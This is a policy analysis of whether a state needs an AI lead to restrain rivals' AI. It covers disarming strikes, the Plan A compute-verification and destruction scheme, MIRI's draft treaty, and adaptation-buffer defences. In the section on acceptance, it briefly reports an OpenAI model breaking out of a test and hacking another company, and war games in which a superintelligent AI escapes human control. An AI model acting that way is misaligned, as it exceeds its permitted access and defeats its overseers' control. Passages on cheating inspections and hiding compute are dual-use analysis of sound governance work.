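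China stores most of its warheads apart from its missiles, which is a large weakness. Kristensen and Korda think it may have deployed only about 34 warheads. A surprise attack in peacetime might therefore catch most of the arsenal unready, if the attacker knew where the storage sites were. But an attack on data centres would end the surprise, and China could begin loading warheads and dispersing launchers at once. An enforcing state that wanted to rule out retaliation would therefore have to disarm China before or while striking the data centres.

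### How an AI lead could change the odds

Well before current AI systems existed, some researchers thought nuclear forces were becoming vulnerable. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary of a 2017 article by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, argues that more accurate weapons and better remote sensing were eroding the basis of deterrence. According to *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), new sensors and data analysis may leave states unable to guarantee a response to a nuclear first strike.

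Pimpale's argument about AI rests mainly on cost. He says a disarming strike has always been physically possible, but the satellites, drones and interceptors it requires have been too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the side building interceptors loses. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 and the rival has no such AI, the advantage reverses. Pimpale thinks AI-assisted research could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s.

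Pimpale's own figures only partly support this. At two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. A tenfold reduction would depend on factories as well as better models, because the companies would also have to cut production costs by about 70% to 80%. Pimpale does expect components to become cheaper. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out its orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. He also expects larger savings on defence products, because they involve more paperwork.

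Large satellite constellations also take time to build, and rivals would see the launches. Winter-Levy therefore thinks the outcome depends on whether the leader can turn AI progress into military advantage faster than its rivals can adapt. He makes an exception for software that gets more out of intelligence the leader already collects, because a rival might not know that its launchers had become easier to find. A lead of a few months could matter most with this kind of software, although the leader still couldn't rehearse the attack.

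Some disagree that a disarming strike must be almost perfect to be useful. American policy has long favoured damage limitation, on the view that losing 20 cities is much worse than losing two. On that view, partial success would reduce *D* and might make a rival less confident that the United States would back down. An enforcing state might then need only part of what dominance requires.

A state with a moderate lead might also face a more frightened opponent. *Against racing to AGI* warns that states afraid of losing their nuclear weapons will move towards hair-trigger alert and react to increasingly ambiguous signs of attack. Press notes that even researchers who doubt AI's value for tracking concede that governments will become less confident that their own forces would survive. Such a government could mistake missiles flying towards its data centres, or a cyberattack on them, for the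 start of a disarming strike. A lead large enough to frighten a rival but too small to disarm it might therefore make enforcement riskier than a small lead would.

### Whether the nuclear threat is believable

A government that destroyed American cities in response to losing a data centre could expect to lose its own cities soon afterwards, so it would do better to accept the loss or retaliate in kind. If both sides know this, the nuclear threat may not deter a limited attack, and the enforcing state may not need dominance.

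Political scientists call the underlying idea the stability–instability paradox, which Glenn Snyder described in the 1960s. When two states both have secure nuclear forces, neither can gain from all-out nuclear war, so each expects the other to avoid one. This makes nuclear war less likely, but it also makes smaller attacks safer, because the victim has good reason not to escalate. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* includes the paradox among the Cold War ideas still valuable for thinking about AI. For enforcement, the paradox suggests that a state may be safer attacking a rival's data centre if it plainly cannot disarm that rival, because the rival then has less reason to fear for its nuclear forces.

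Nuclear powers have tolerated serious attacks. In 2025 Ukraine used smuggled drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But the two countries were already at war, and Ukraine was not threatening to deny Russia a technology that might decide its future.

Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks there is certainly some level below which an attack on AI would carry little or no risk of a nuclear response. Neither side can be sure in advance where that level is. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends that states build data centres in remote places, as they did with missile silos. A remote site would let an attacker destroy chips without killing many people. But Mueller notes that the defender could instead place its facilities near civilians to make escalation seem more likely.

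Covert attacks should carry a lower risk, since the victim may not know whom to blame. But Mueller expects that attacks small enough to hide will often do limited damage. He thinks crippling the American AI sector by physical force would take more than a few low-casualty strikes, and that much the same is true of China's.

The risk also accumulates if the enforcing state has to keep attacking as its rival installs new chips. If each strike had a 2% chance of bringing a nuclear response, a campaign of 20 strikes would have about a 33% chance of bringing at least one. The risk per strike might fall if early strikes passed without a response, or rise as the rival lost patience. Either way, the argument that enforcement requires dominance is much stronger for a long bombing campaign than for covert sabotage or a single strike.

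A rival might also make a more credible nuclear threat. Lieber and Press (2016) argue that preventing nuclear conflict will be much harder than many analysts realise, partly because using a nuclear weapon is not always suicidal. China could, for instance, use one weapon against a warship or a remote base and leave the United States to decide whether to continue. This would break China's pledge, repeated in November 2025, never to use nuclear weapons first. The pledge makes no exception for attacks on data centres, but other governments cannot know whether China would keep it after losing a project its leaders considered vital.

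If the pledge did hold, the paradox would protect China's non-nuclear retaliation too. China could attack American data centres, satellites or power stations, expecting the United States to be just as reluctant to start a nuclear war. To fare better than China in such an exchange, the United States would need better cyber and conventional forces, or better-protected sites, but it would not need to be able to find China's submarines.

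## The case that agreement can replace superiority

Retaliation threatens an enforcing state mainly because its rival never agreed to the limits. A rival that did agree could declare its data centres, admit inspectors and even let the other side switch off its chips. The enforcing state would then need less espionage, fewer weapons and perhaps no lead in AI. Supporters of this approach do not expect the United States and China to trust each other, so they propose checks meant to work between enemies.

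### Plan A

The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. This year-by-year scenario recommends a course of action instead of predicting one. In it, AI companies are on track to reach superintelligence in 2030, but the two governments agree to ban runaway automated AI research, which delays superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director and a former OpenAI researcher, sets out the principles in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. AI would improve at roughly its historical pace. Developers would publish how they train their models, which would let companies in other countries catch up. If the deal failed, each side could destroy the computing power the other had added since signing. Plan A therefore deliberately gives up most of the American lead.

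In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, explains how the two governments could control chips. They could order the few companies that design and make advanced AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and could station inspectors in the factories. Sales records would help them trace existing chips outside the large data centres. The governments would then move nearly all chips, old and new, into licensed sites that the other side's auditors could inspect.

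In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo described two kinds of site. One kind would serve customers and keep their conversations private. Its chips would have slow connections, making it very inefficient for training, which requires chips to exchange large amounts of data. The other kind would train models and do research, and would publish logs of all its activity. Auditors from the United States, China and perhaps countries such as Singapore and Switzerland would check that the logs were complete. Kokotajlo prefers constant publication to monthly inspections because a developer could do a lot between visits, and a few officials might mistake dangerous work for harmless safety research. With published logs, rival companies would also be reading, and they would have a strong incentive to complain.

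The last part of the design is what Kokotajlo's team calls mutually assured compute destruction. New chips would stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. In case someone found a way around the codes, the United States would also build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them. The operators would probably destroy their chips before letting an enemy take them. Each country would keep roughly the compute it had before the deal. Kokotajlo admits that this could still lead to a world war, but he thinks war would be less likely than if China had to fire missiles at data centres in Virginia.

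The blogger Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls this a version of MAIM. Unlike in the original, neither side would have to break into the other's systems, because each would have given the other the means to shut them down. Consent would make the other parts of enforcement easier too. Published logs would reveal much of what countries would otherwise need spies to learn, and control of the chip factories would keep a country that cheated from replacing the chips it lost. None of this requires one country to have better AI than the other.

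### Checking compliance

A verification system could have several layers, so that a cheat who got past one might still be caught by another. Inspectors would first have to know where the chips are. Marsh proposes a registry that records the location and owner of every advanced AI chip. Chips might also report their own location, using a secret key to prove their identity, which would save inspectors many visits. But anyone who extracted a chip's key could fake its location.

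Smuggling complicates a registry. If smugglers have brought chips into China without the government's knowledge, Beijing cannot show them to American inspectors even if it wants to, and Washington may assume that they are in a secret project. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that, for a deal, China's knowing where its chips are matters more than the United States' knowing. He would either enforce export controls properly or repeal them.

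Another layer would check what the chips are doing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, describes a scheme in which data centres would install simple devices built only for verification, and the two sides would set up a shared data centre that both had checked. The shared site could run calculations on sensitive information without revealing it, so a company might prove that it had followed the rules without showing a rival government its model.

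People would provide another layer of verification. Auditors can question staff, and employees can report violations that no device would detect. Kokotajlo's list of steps the United States could take now includes protecting whistleblowers, but a government determined to cheat could choose loyal staff and threaten their families.

Suppose each of three layers had a 30% chance of missing a violation. If their failures were independent, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, because a state that controls a building, its power supply and its workers can try to defeat every layer at once.

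Much of this equipment is not ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that states could check some agreements with existing hardware, and rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Alexander expects the technology for Plan A to take one to two years. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's website, offers a first general design for readers to check for flaws on paper before anyone tries to break it in a laboratory. IFP, a Washington think tank, is still recommending that government and industry build prototypes, test beds and a first fully verifiable data centre.

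Cost seems to be a smaller obstacle than time. Kokotajlo's team estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. But his median forecast for full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. If he and Alexander are both right, a programme that started in early 2027 might finish only months before the two governments needed it.

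Marsh suggests that a first deal should only let each country follow the other's AI progress and inspect its large data centres, without limiting what either may build. That would test the monitoring and inspection methods while little depended on them.

### Plan B

Kokotajlo's team also describes what the United States might do without an agreement. In Plan B, it slows its own developers somewhat for safety and slows China without China's consent. The mildest version uses very strict export controls, and stronger versions add cyber sabotage and then strikes on data centres. Kokotajlo puts the present American lead at about six months, while Marsh's earlier version of Plan B calls for at least a year. The United States would have to double its lead, either by moving faster itself or by doing more damage to China.

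Marsh ranks Plan B below Plan A partly because sabotage would gain much less time than a deal and might lead to a world war. Plan B also has no clear ending. The United States could use its AI to impose its will on China, or hand control to AI systems it had not had time to make trustworthy. China might foresee either and attack first. The two countries could still make a deal later, but by then each would have spent years making chips that the other had no chance to count. Marsh also worries about power within the United States, since a government in a secret race would have an excuse to keep the best models for itself.

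The comparison assumes that China would sign and keep a deal like Plan A. If China refused or broke the deal, the United States would have to choose among Plan B, slowing its own developers less, and not slowing them at all.

A lead could also help bring about an agreement. The further ahead the United States is, the worse China's prospects without a deal, and the more China should be willing to accept. But a larger lead also makes the United States more confident that it can do without a deal. Marsh does not know which effect is stronger and so is wary of policies meant to widen the gap. IFP wants to extend the American lead while developing tools for verification.

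### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's November 2025 proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is stricter than Plan A, which lets developers train better models under supervision. The agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence until it could continue safely, but people could keep using current AI systems that are safe.

The draft limits the total number of arithmetic operations a training run can use. Inspectors can estimate this total by multiplying the number of chips, the speed of each and the time they run. An H100 performs roughly 400 trillion useful operations per second during training. If the limit were 10^25 operations, 10,000 of these chips would reach it in about a month, but 100 chips would need about eight years. Inspectors can therefore count chips to find which sites could break the limit, and concentrate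 on checking how those sites use their chips.

Any fixed limit on training becomes less useful as researchers learn to do more with the same compute, so the draft also prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. A ban on research would be much harder to check than a limit on training, because some of the work needs only a few people and a few chips.

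The United States and China would together have overwhelming superiority over most countries that refused to join, so the draft substitutes agreement for superiority only between the two leaders. If one of them left or cheated, the other would again face a nuclear power that it could not safely attack.

Kokotajlo calls a complete halt Plan S and thinks it might be better than Plan A if governments maintained it, but he doubts they would. Alexander points out that the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in 2026. Alexander concludes that an AI deal should achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

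### Staying ahead of secret projects

Neither proposal can guarantee that inspectors will find every chip. Kokotajlo's team assumes that about 1.5% of existing chips might escape the count, and proving that nothing is missing may be impossible. Plan A instead aims to keep the monitored projects far ahead of anything a state could run in secret. The deal would still depend on a compute lead, but the United States and China would share it, with declared projects ahead of hidden ones.

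According to Astral Codex Ten, the team calculates that a secret project with so few chips would need more than a decade to become dangerous. Kokotajlo adds that if it could reach superintelligence in two years, the monitored projects could get there within months because they have far more compute. Even if so, the agreement forbids them to try, so their extra compute would protect the two countries only if someone discovered the secret project early enough to stop it or to let the monitored projects speed up.

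Publishing all research would also help the secret project, which could copy the methods. Plan A is meant to limit this by drawing most progress from additional chips, which the secret project could not copy, and restricting the use of new algorithms. Under the MIRI draft there would be less new research to copy, but the monitored projects would not be advancing, so the secret project would eventually catch up if nobody found it.

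Inspectors also achieve little unless a cheat expects to be punished. Suppose China broke the rules at its declared sites. If the United States switched off China's new chips, China would do the same to America's, at a cost *K* to the American economy. If the United States thought the Chinese project had a probability *r* of causing harm *H*, switching off the chips would be worthwhile only if *rH* exceeded *K*. *K* would grow every year as more of the economy came to run on AI, so the American threat to switch off China's chips would become less credible unless the danger seemed to grow too.

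Kokotajlo wants *K* to be high because he does not want governments destroying data centres over a tariff. He accepts that the threat would then prevent only actions that badly frightened a major power. His example is a Chinese company working on AI that can keep learning on the job, which might defeat existing safety methods. If China's regulator approved the work, the United States would probably respond with tariffs or diplomatic pressure, and the work might continue. His greatest worry about Plan A is that regulators will approve something that turns out to be very dangerous.

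### What happens if the deal breaks

Tom Davidson makes the most detailed objection in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Plan A is a deal that holds back software progress while companies keep building data centres. By 2033 the world would have about 100 times as much compute as in 2030, and by 2040 about 10,000 times as much. If the deal then collapsed, automated AI research would run far faster than if nobody had signed it.

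The speedup depends on how strongly research responds to compute. If ten times the compute makes research *s* times as fast, then *N* times the compute makes it *s*^(log₁₀ *N*) times as fast. Davidson puts *s* at about 5 and attributes that figure to Kokotajlo's team, but Kokotajlo told Lawfare it was about 3. The table shows how long a year of automated research would take under each assumption.

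| Deal collapses in | Compute compared with 2030 | If *s* = 5 | If *s* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 41 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 4.5 days |

Even the slower figures would leave governments little time to react, and the table counts only the additional chips. Companies would also have published algorithms that regulators considered too dangerous to use, and a cheat could start using all of them immediately. A lead of a few days might then be decisive. Each government would know this and might be tempted to break the deal before the other did.

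Plan A proposes destroying the new compute, but Davidson doubts that this would happen in time. A cheat might deceive the monitoring system for several days and copy its improved models to another location before anyone acted. It might also disable the switches or send troops to defend its data centres. Enforcement would be harder with more participants. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, so neither could shut them all down alone.

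Davidson is most concerned that governments would choose not to punish a cheat. Fear of retaliation discourages nuclear attacks, and under Plan A it would also discourage punishment, since a government that destroyed a cheat's data centres would lose its own in return. To stop the cheat from quickly rebuilding, the destruction would also have to include chip factories and AI-run industry, which by the late 2030s might make up most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to lift export controls on its chips, and he expects far stronger pressure against destroying most of the economy.

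China would have a further reason to hesitate before punishing an American violation, because doing so would increase its disadvantage in compute from less than two to one to ten to one. In Plan A's projections for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%, but the United States has 80% of the older chips that would survive and China has 8%. An American threat to end the deal would therefore be more believable than a Chinese one. The United States would have given up its lead in compute only for as long as the agreement lasted.

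Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects to making the data centres so vulnerable. A state with a second-strike capability has time to find out whether a warning is real, but a state whose data centres the other side can seize or switch off does not. In a crisis, either government might move first for fear of losing everything, or react to a false alarm.

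Davidson would reverse the plan by banning new data centres and chip factories and letting software improve slowly. It would then be less dangerous if the agreement collapsed, because a cheat would need years to build the compute. Governments could also allow more chips later if the ban turned out to be a mistake, but would find it very hard to destroy chips their economies depended on. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative, but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm and that plentiful compute would let developers choose safer, less efficient designs. Better software is also easier for a secret project to steal. Neither claims to be sure which version is safer.

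### Whether both governments would accept

China would need a way to verify that the United States was complying. In the scenarios Kokotajlo's team wrote for the plans without a deal, negotiations fail because Washington refuses to allow this. Plan A would go much further, letting China read the logs of American training runs and switch off American chips.

China's main reason to accept the deal is that it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. That is also a reason for the United States to refuse. Davidson worries that Plan A would nearly close the gap in compute and completely close the gap in algorithms. If the deal then failed, China's larger manufacturing base might let it win. He still supports the basic idea of Plan A because he thinks it reduces the danger of an AI takeover more than it raises the danger of Chinese dominance.

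Kokotajlo guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want a deal. His case to American officials is that winning the race might not benefit the country, because they might lose control of superintelligence or whoever controlled it might become a dictator at home. Chinese leaders may need persuading too, since he believes they don't currently take loss of control very seriously and think time is on their side.

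He now thinks the plan should have begun with American regulation. Chinese developers copy so much from American ones that slowing the Americans would slow both, without any treaty. He suggests requiring AI companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and training. China might catch up a little, but the United States could start at once, and a working system at home might make an agreement easier to negotiate.

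The team puts the probability of something like Plan A at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo's estimate rose from 15% to 18% after an OpenAI model broke out of a test in July 2026 and hacked another company, Hugging Face. He has also run about 100 war games in which people play the governments and AI companies. The American and Chinese players quite often agreed to shut AI development down, but usually only after a superintelligent AI had escaped human control.

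The two governments have discussed AI before, but their aims were much more modest than Plan A's. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss its risks, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Any deal like Plan A would depend on inspections, but that commitment included none. Friedman thinks limited cooperation with China is possible, and mentions crisis hotlines and managed access to declared civilian data centres.

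## The case for defending against rivals' AI instead of preventing it

A state that cannot get its rivals to accept limits, and does not want to attack them, can let them build dangerous AI and prepare for what they might do with it. It would still try to stay ahead, because the country that leads in AI usually reaches each dangerous capability first. It can use the time before others catch up to repair software, stock medical supplies or build other defences. On this view, the lead only has to last longer than these preparations take, and does not have to be large enough to stop anyone's project.

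### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) replies to the part of *Superintelligence Strategy* about terrorists. She accepts that AI could soon help small groups attack power grids or make biological weapons, but doubts that governments could keep such AI from them for more than a couple of years.

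Toner's main reason is that the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly, even though the best system in the world costs more to train each year. She says that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip just a couple of years later. A government can monitor the most advanced systems by watching a few enormous data centres, but to keep everyone from one fixed ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox, it has to watch more people every year.

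Uranium has been easier to control than AI because nobody has found a way to make a bomb with less and less of it. Even so, enforcing nuclear nonproliferation has taken an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Sherman (2026) writes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls on software and data have done far worse than controls on physical goods.

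*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already urged governments to reduce the harm that an AI capability does once it has spread, as a complement to controlling who has it. Toner adds an emphasis on timing. If rivals get a capability *L* months after the leader, and the leader needs *r* months to recognise the danger and *t* months to prepare, the defences are ready in time when *r* + *t* is less than *L*. Toner would increase *L* a little, for instance by having companies keep their newest models private for a while. She would also reduce *r* by forecasting dangerous capabilities, so that preparations could start before anyone had them.

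Defenders can have little time to prepare before rivals catch up. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues estimate that Chinese and freely downloadable models lag the leading American ones by about eight months. When they wrote, they thought the United States had about four months left to prepare before Chinese organisations had a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. They want a larger American lead partly because it would give defenders more time. Defence may therefore need a lead too, but the leader can use that lead without threatening anyone.

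Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available and call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They also think AI will change society only as fast as people and organisations can change. That could put defenders at a disadvantage, because a group of hackers can start using a new model the day it comes out, while thousands of hospitals and water companies may need years to replace old equipment.

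Toner limits her argument to misuse by people such as terrorists and does not apply it to the most advanced systems. She thinks chip export controls could realistically reduce the number of countries and companies able to build those systems. A rival state is a harder opponent than a terrorist group because it can spend billions of dollars looking for what the leader has failed to protect. Toner is also much less hopeful that adaptation would help if an AI system escaped human control. Repaired software and stockpiled masks might not protect the United States if China lost control of a superintelligence.

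### Defence between great powers

Michael Mazarr of RAND applies the idea to the United States and China in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He proposes that the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other closely and invest heavily in withstanding cyberattacks, disasters and other harm from AI. The United States would have to avoid falling decisively behind but would not need to be ahead.

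Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. No single step would then let one country dominate its rival. He thinks the danger is more likely to be a series of separate threats, such as a lethal pathogen or an attack on critical infrastructure, and that few of them would come from great powers.

If automated AI research proved very fast, his plan would be in trouble. During an eight-month lead, the leader might face dozens of dangerous capabilities instead of one or two, and it would have to prepare for all of them at once with the same officials and factories. Toner says she does not like the world's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years alongside economic and political upheaval.

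Part of Mazarr's plan would also make an agreement harder to verify. He suggests hiding and dispersing American AI infrastructure so that nobody could destroy it in a first strike. Inspectors would then have more trouble finding the data centres, and China would have less reason to believe that none of them contained a forbidden project.

### Cyber defence

Anthropic deliberately created an adaptation buffer in April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was far better at hacking than earlier ones. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The older model's results would have given little warning of this. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, so it kept Mythos Preview from the public and let selected organisations use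 it to repair their software through Project Glasswing.

Finding software flaws has proved easier than fixing them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly a month. Anthropic also searched open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. The share of fixed flaws has probably risen since, because many of the reports were recent and developers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public.

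Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that outside experts had reviewed 1,900 of 23,019 possible flaws of all levels of severity. About nine in ten of those reviewed were real. If the rest are similar, attackers with a comparable model could find thousands of flaws that nobody has repaired.

Companies fixing their own code worked much faster, repairing more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview. The slow part seems to be organising people to check and install repairs, so extra months may help a defender more than a better model would. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes giving about 150 more organisations access in June, still very few compared with the number that run vulnerable software.

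Fist and colleagues report that AI's cyber capabilities double about every five months. At that rate, an eight-month lead makes the defender's models about three times as capable as the attacker's (2^(8/5) ≈ 3). That advantage does little to protect a hospital that has not updated its computers. The defender has to protect a wide range of systems because an attacker needs only one way in. But the defender does not have to be ahead in every kind of hacking. For example, requiring a second proof of identity at login can stop an attacker with a stolen password, however sophisticated the theft was.

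For some software, a defender might eventually need no lead at all. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude wrote computer-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. If a proof shows that no input can crash a program, even an attacker with a better model cannot find one that does, so the defender does not have to keep its models ahead of the attacker's.

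The proofs so far are narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 specified ways of feeding data into the libraries, only for inputs below 64 megabytes and only on a model of one type of processor running Linux. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, warn that a proof applies only to its own model of the software and statement of what the software should do. A program can run without crashing and still show one customer another customer's bank account. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that automated tools rarely flag such errors, which break unwritten rules about how a program should behave.

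When defences fall behind, governments may go back to prevention. Fist and colleagues say that the US government restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Claude Fable in 2026, and that it might not have done so if important software had been secure and experts could have repaired new flaws quickly.

Good cyber defence would also make enforcement harder. American and Chinese data centres use some of the same open-source software, so a published fix protects both. A government that wanted to be able to sabotage a Chinese training run would be tempted to keep some flaws secret, but China's AI might then find them and use them against American systems.

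### Biological defence

A biological attack may take less time to prepare than the defence against it. In 2017 news emerged that a small Canadian team had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox not known to harm people, from DNA ordered by mail. The work took about six months and cost around $100,000. The team were expert virologists, but AI may help people with much less skill do similar work.

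The COVID-19 vaccines were the fastest ever developed, and they still took almost a year. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the American company Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Britain and the United States did not authorise their first vaccines until December, because the companies had to test them on tens of thousands of people and build up production. AI could make the design better, but it could not have saved much time at that stage.

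Fist and colleagues think AI will help attackers more than defenders, because attackers mostly lack information and practical know-how, which AI can supply, while defenders mostly lack factories and equipment. The evidence that AI helps novices make biological weapons is weaker. The effect measured in mid-2025 was not significant, although models have since improved on every biology benchmark. In *Newly created viruses are a warning* (September 2026), Guerra reported that scientists had used AI to produce novel viruses, and called for several layers of defence before anyone could build a biological weapon.

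An eight-month lead would be too short for a vaccine that took eleven months. Even a two-year lead might not help, because a government could know that AI can design dangerous viruses without knowing which virus someone will choose. Work on a specific vaccine may have to wait until people are already ill.

The time would be more useful for defences that work against many diseases. Fist and colleagues recommend spending $80 million a year on an early-warning system that looks for unfamiliar pathogens in wastewater and in samples from travellers and patients. They also want the United States to stockpile respirators, keep vaccine factories ready and test devices that clean the air in buildings. A country well behind in AI could do most of this if it had the money and started early enough.

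The defender also does not have to be ahead at every stage. A terrorist has to obtain a pathogen, grow it and release it, and failing at any of these steps ends the attack. Fist and colleagues want Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. These checks would do little against a government, which can make its own DNA.

A government also has reason to hold back because an epidemic could spread to its own population and its victim might retaliate. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) treat the ability to identify an attacker as a form of deterrence, alongside better detection and response. Identifying the attacker might take advanced AI, but punishing a state depends on the victim's military and economic strength.

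### Missile defence

A rival could use AI to build missiles that are cheaper or harder to intercept. A better missile shield could defend against them, but it could also threaten the rival. If the United States could shoot down nearly all of China's missiles, it could attack China without much fear of retaliation. Repairing software or buying respirators doesn't pose this threat, because China could still retaliate against a nuclear attack.

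The United States and the Soviet Union recognised this in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Each promised not to build a defence of its whole territory. The treaty allowed both countries two small sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site.

Even 100 interceptors could matter after an American first strike. Suppose each independently has an 80% chance of destroying a warhead. China has about 480 warheads for its intercontinental and submarine missiles, going by Kristensen and Korda's estimates. If it fired them all, 100 interceptors would stop about 80, and about 400 would get through. But if an American attack had already destroyed 95% of them, only 24 would be left. The United States could fire four interceptors at each and would have about a 96% chance of stopping every one. Decoys would lower that chance, but a shield that would be almost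 useless against a Chinese first strike could still work well after an American one, and Chinese planners have to consider that possibility.

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying it needed protection from countries such as North Korea and Iran. It now has 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, far too few to stop a large Russian or Chinese attack. Russia nevertheless built weapons to get around American defences. In 2018 President Putin presented several of them, including a nuclear-powered torpedo and a cruise missile with almost unlimited range, as a response to the American withdrawal.

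The present programme, Golden Dome, is much more ambitious. In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for a shield against missiles from any country, including Russia and China, with some interceptors in space. That May he said it would cost $175 billion and be working before the end of his term. That is a twentieth of Winter-Levy's $3.5 trillion figure for a much less ambitious shield. China and Russia had already issued a joint statement calling the project deeply destabilising.

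Building a shield that could stop a Chinese attack would require a very large lead, and a lead in AI models alone would not be enough. The United States would have to build and launch the interceptors, replace satellites as they wore out, and improve the system faster than China added missiles and decoys. It would also have to be ahead in nearly every area, because China could use other weapons to get around the shield.

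If the shield worked, it would give the United States military dominance, even if the Americans built it only for defence. So defending against a rival's AI in this domain would take about as large a lead as dominance.

China might also respond as it would to any other bid for dominance. It could build more warheads, keep its missiles ready to launch at the first warning, or attack the shield before it was complete. Russia responded after 2002 by building new weapons, and it had many years to do so. If AI let the United States finish a shield in a year or two, China might not have time to build enough weapons to counter it, and attacking early would be more tempting.

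Promising to share defences with rivals might not help, because they might not believe the promise. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, President Reagan offered to share his planned missile defences with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him, saying that the United States would not even share dairy equipment. The two leaders came close to agreeing on very deep nuclear cuts, but the talks failed because Reagan would not confine work on the defences to the laboratory.

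A state can instead protect its ability to retaliate. Mazarr argues that peace in the Cold War depended on secure second-strike forces. Hidden submarines, unlike a shield, leave a rival's deterrent intact. Keeping them hidden might require no lead in AI, as long as methods of finding submarines improve slowly.

Missile submarines might not stay hidden. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask readers to imagine that by 2030 AI has made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. Ten years would then bring a century's worth of progress, and the last of the twelve new American missile submarines would be badly out of date before its first deployment. A country that led in this research would be the first to learn that its own submarines were exposed, and could shift warheads to other forces in time. It would also be the first able to find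 its rival's submarines, and the rival could not easily tell whether it meant to protect its own submarines or hunt the rival's.

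## How much compute a state could hide

Inspectors and attackers both need to know where a rival's chips are. A state that could hide enough of them might sign an agreement and break it in secret, or lose its known data centres in an attack and continue at hidden ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute from a well-run inspection system. By 2029 that might be 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. It is harder to say whether a project of that size would be dangerous, because that depends on how much AI methods improve.

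### What gives a large site away

A large data centre needs a lot of electricity and has to get rid of the heat it produces, and much of the equipment for both usually stands outdoors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how an analyst can recognise such a site from above. A big building with a flat, pale roof is probably a data centre rather than a warehouse if it also has an electrical substation, rows of backup generators and banks of large cooling fans. Pictures taken before the roof goes on can be even more useful, because they may show how many rows of chips the builders have planned for.

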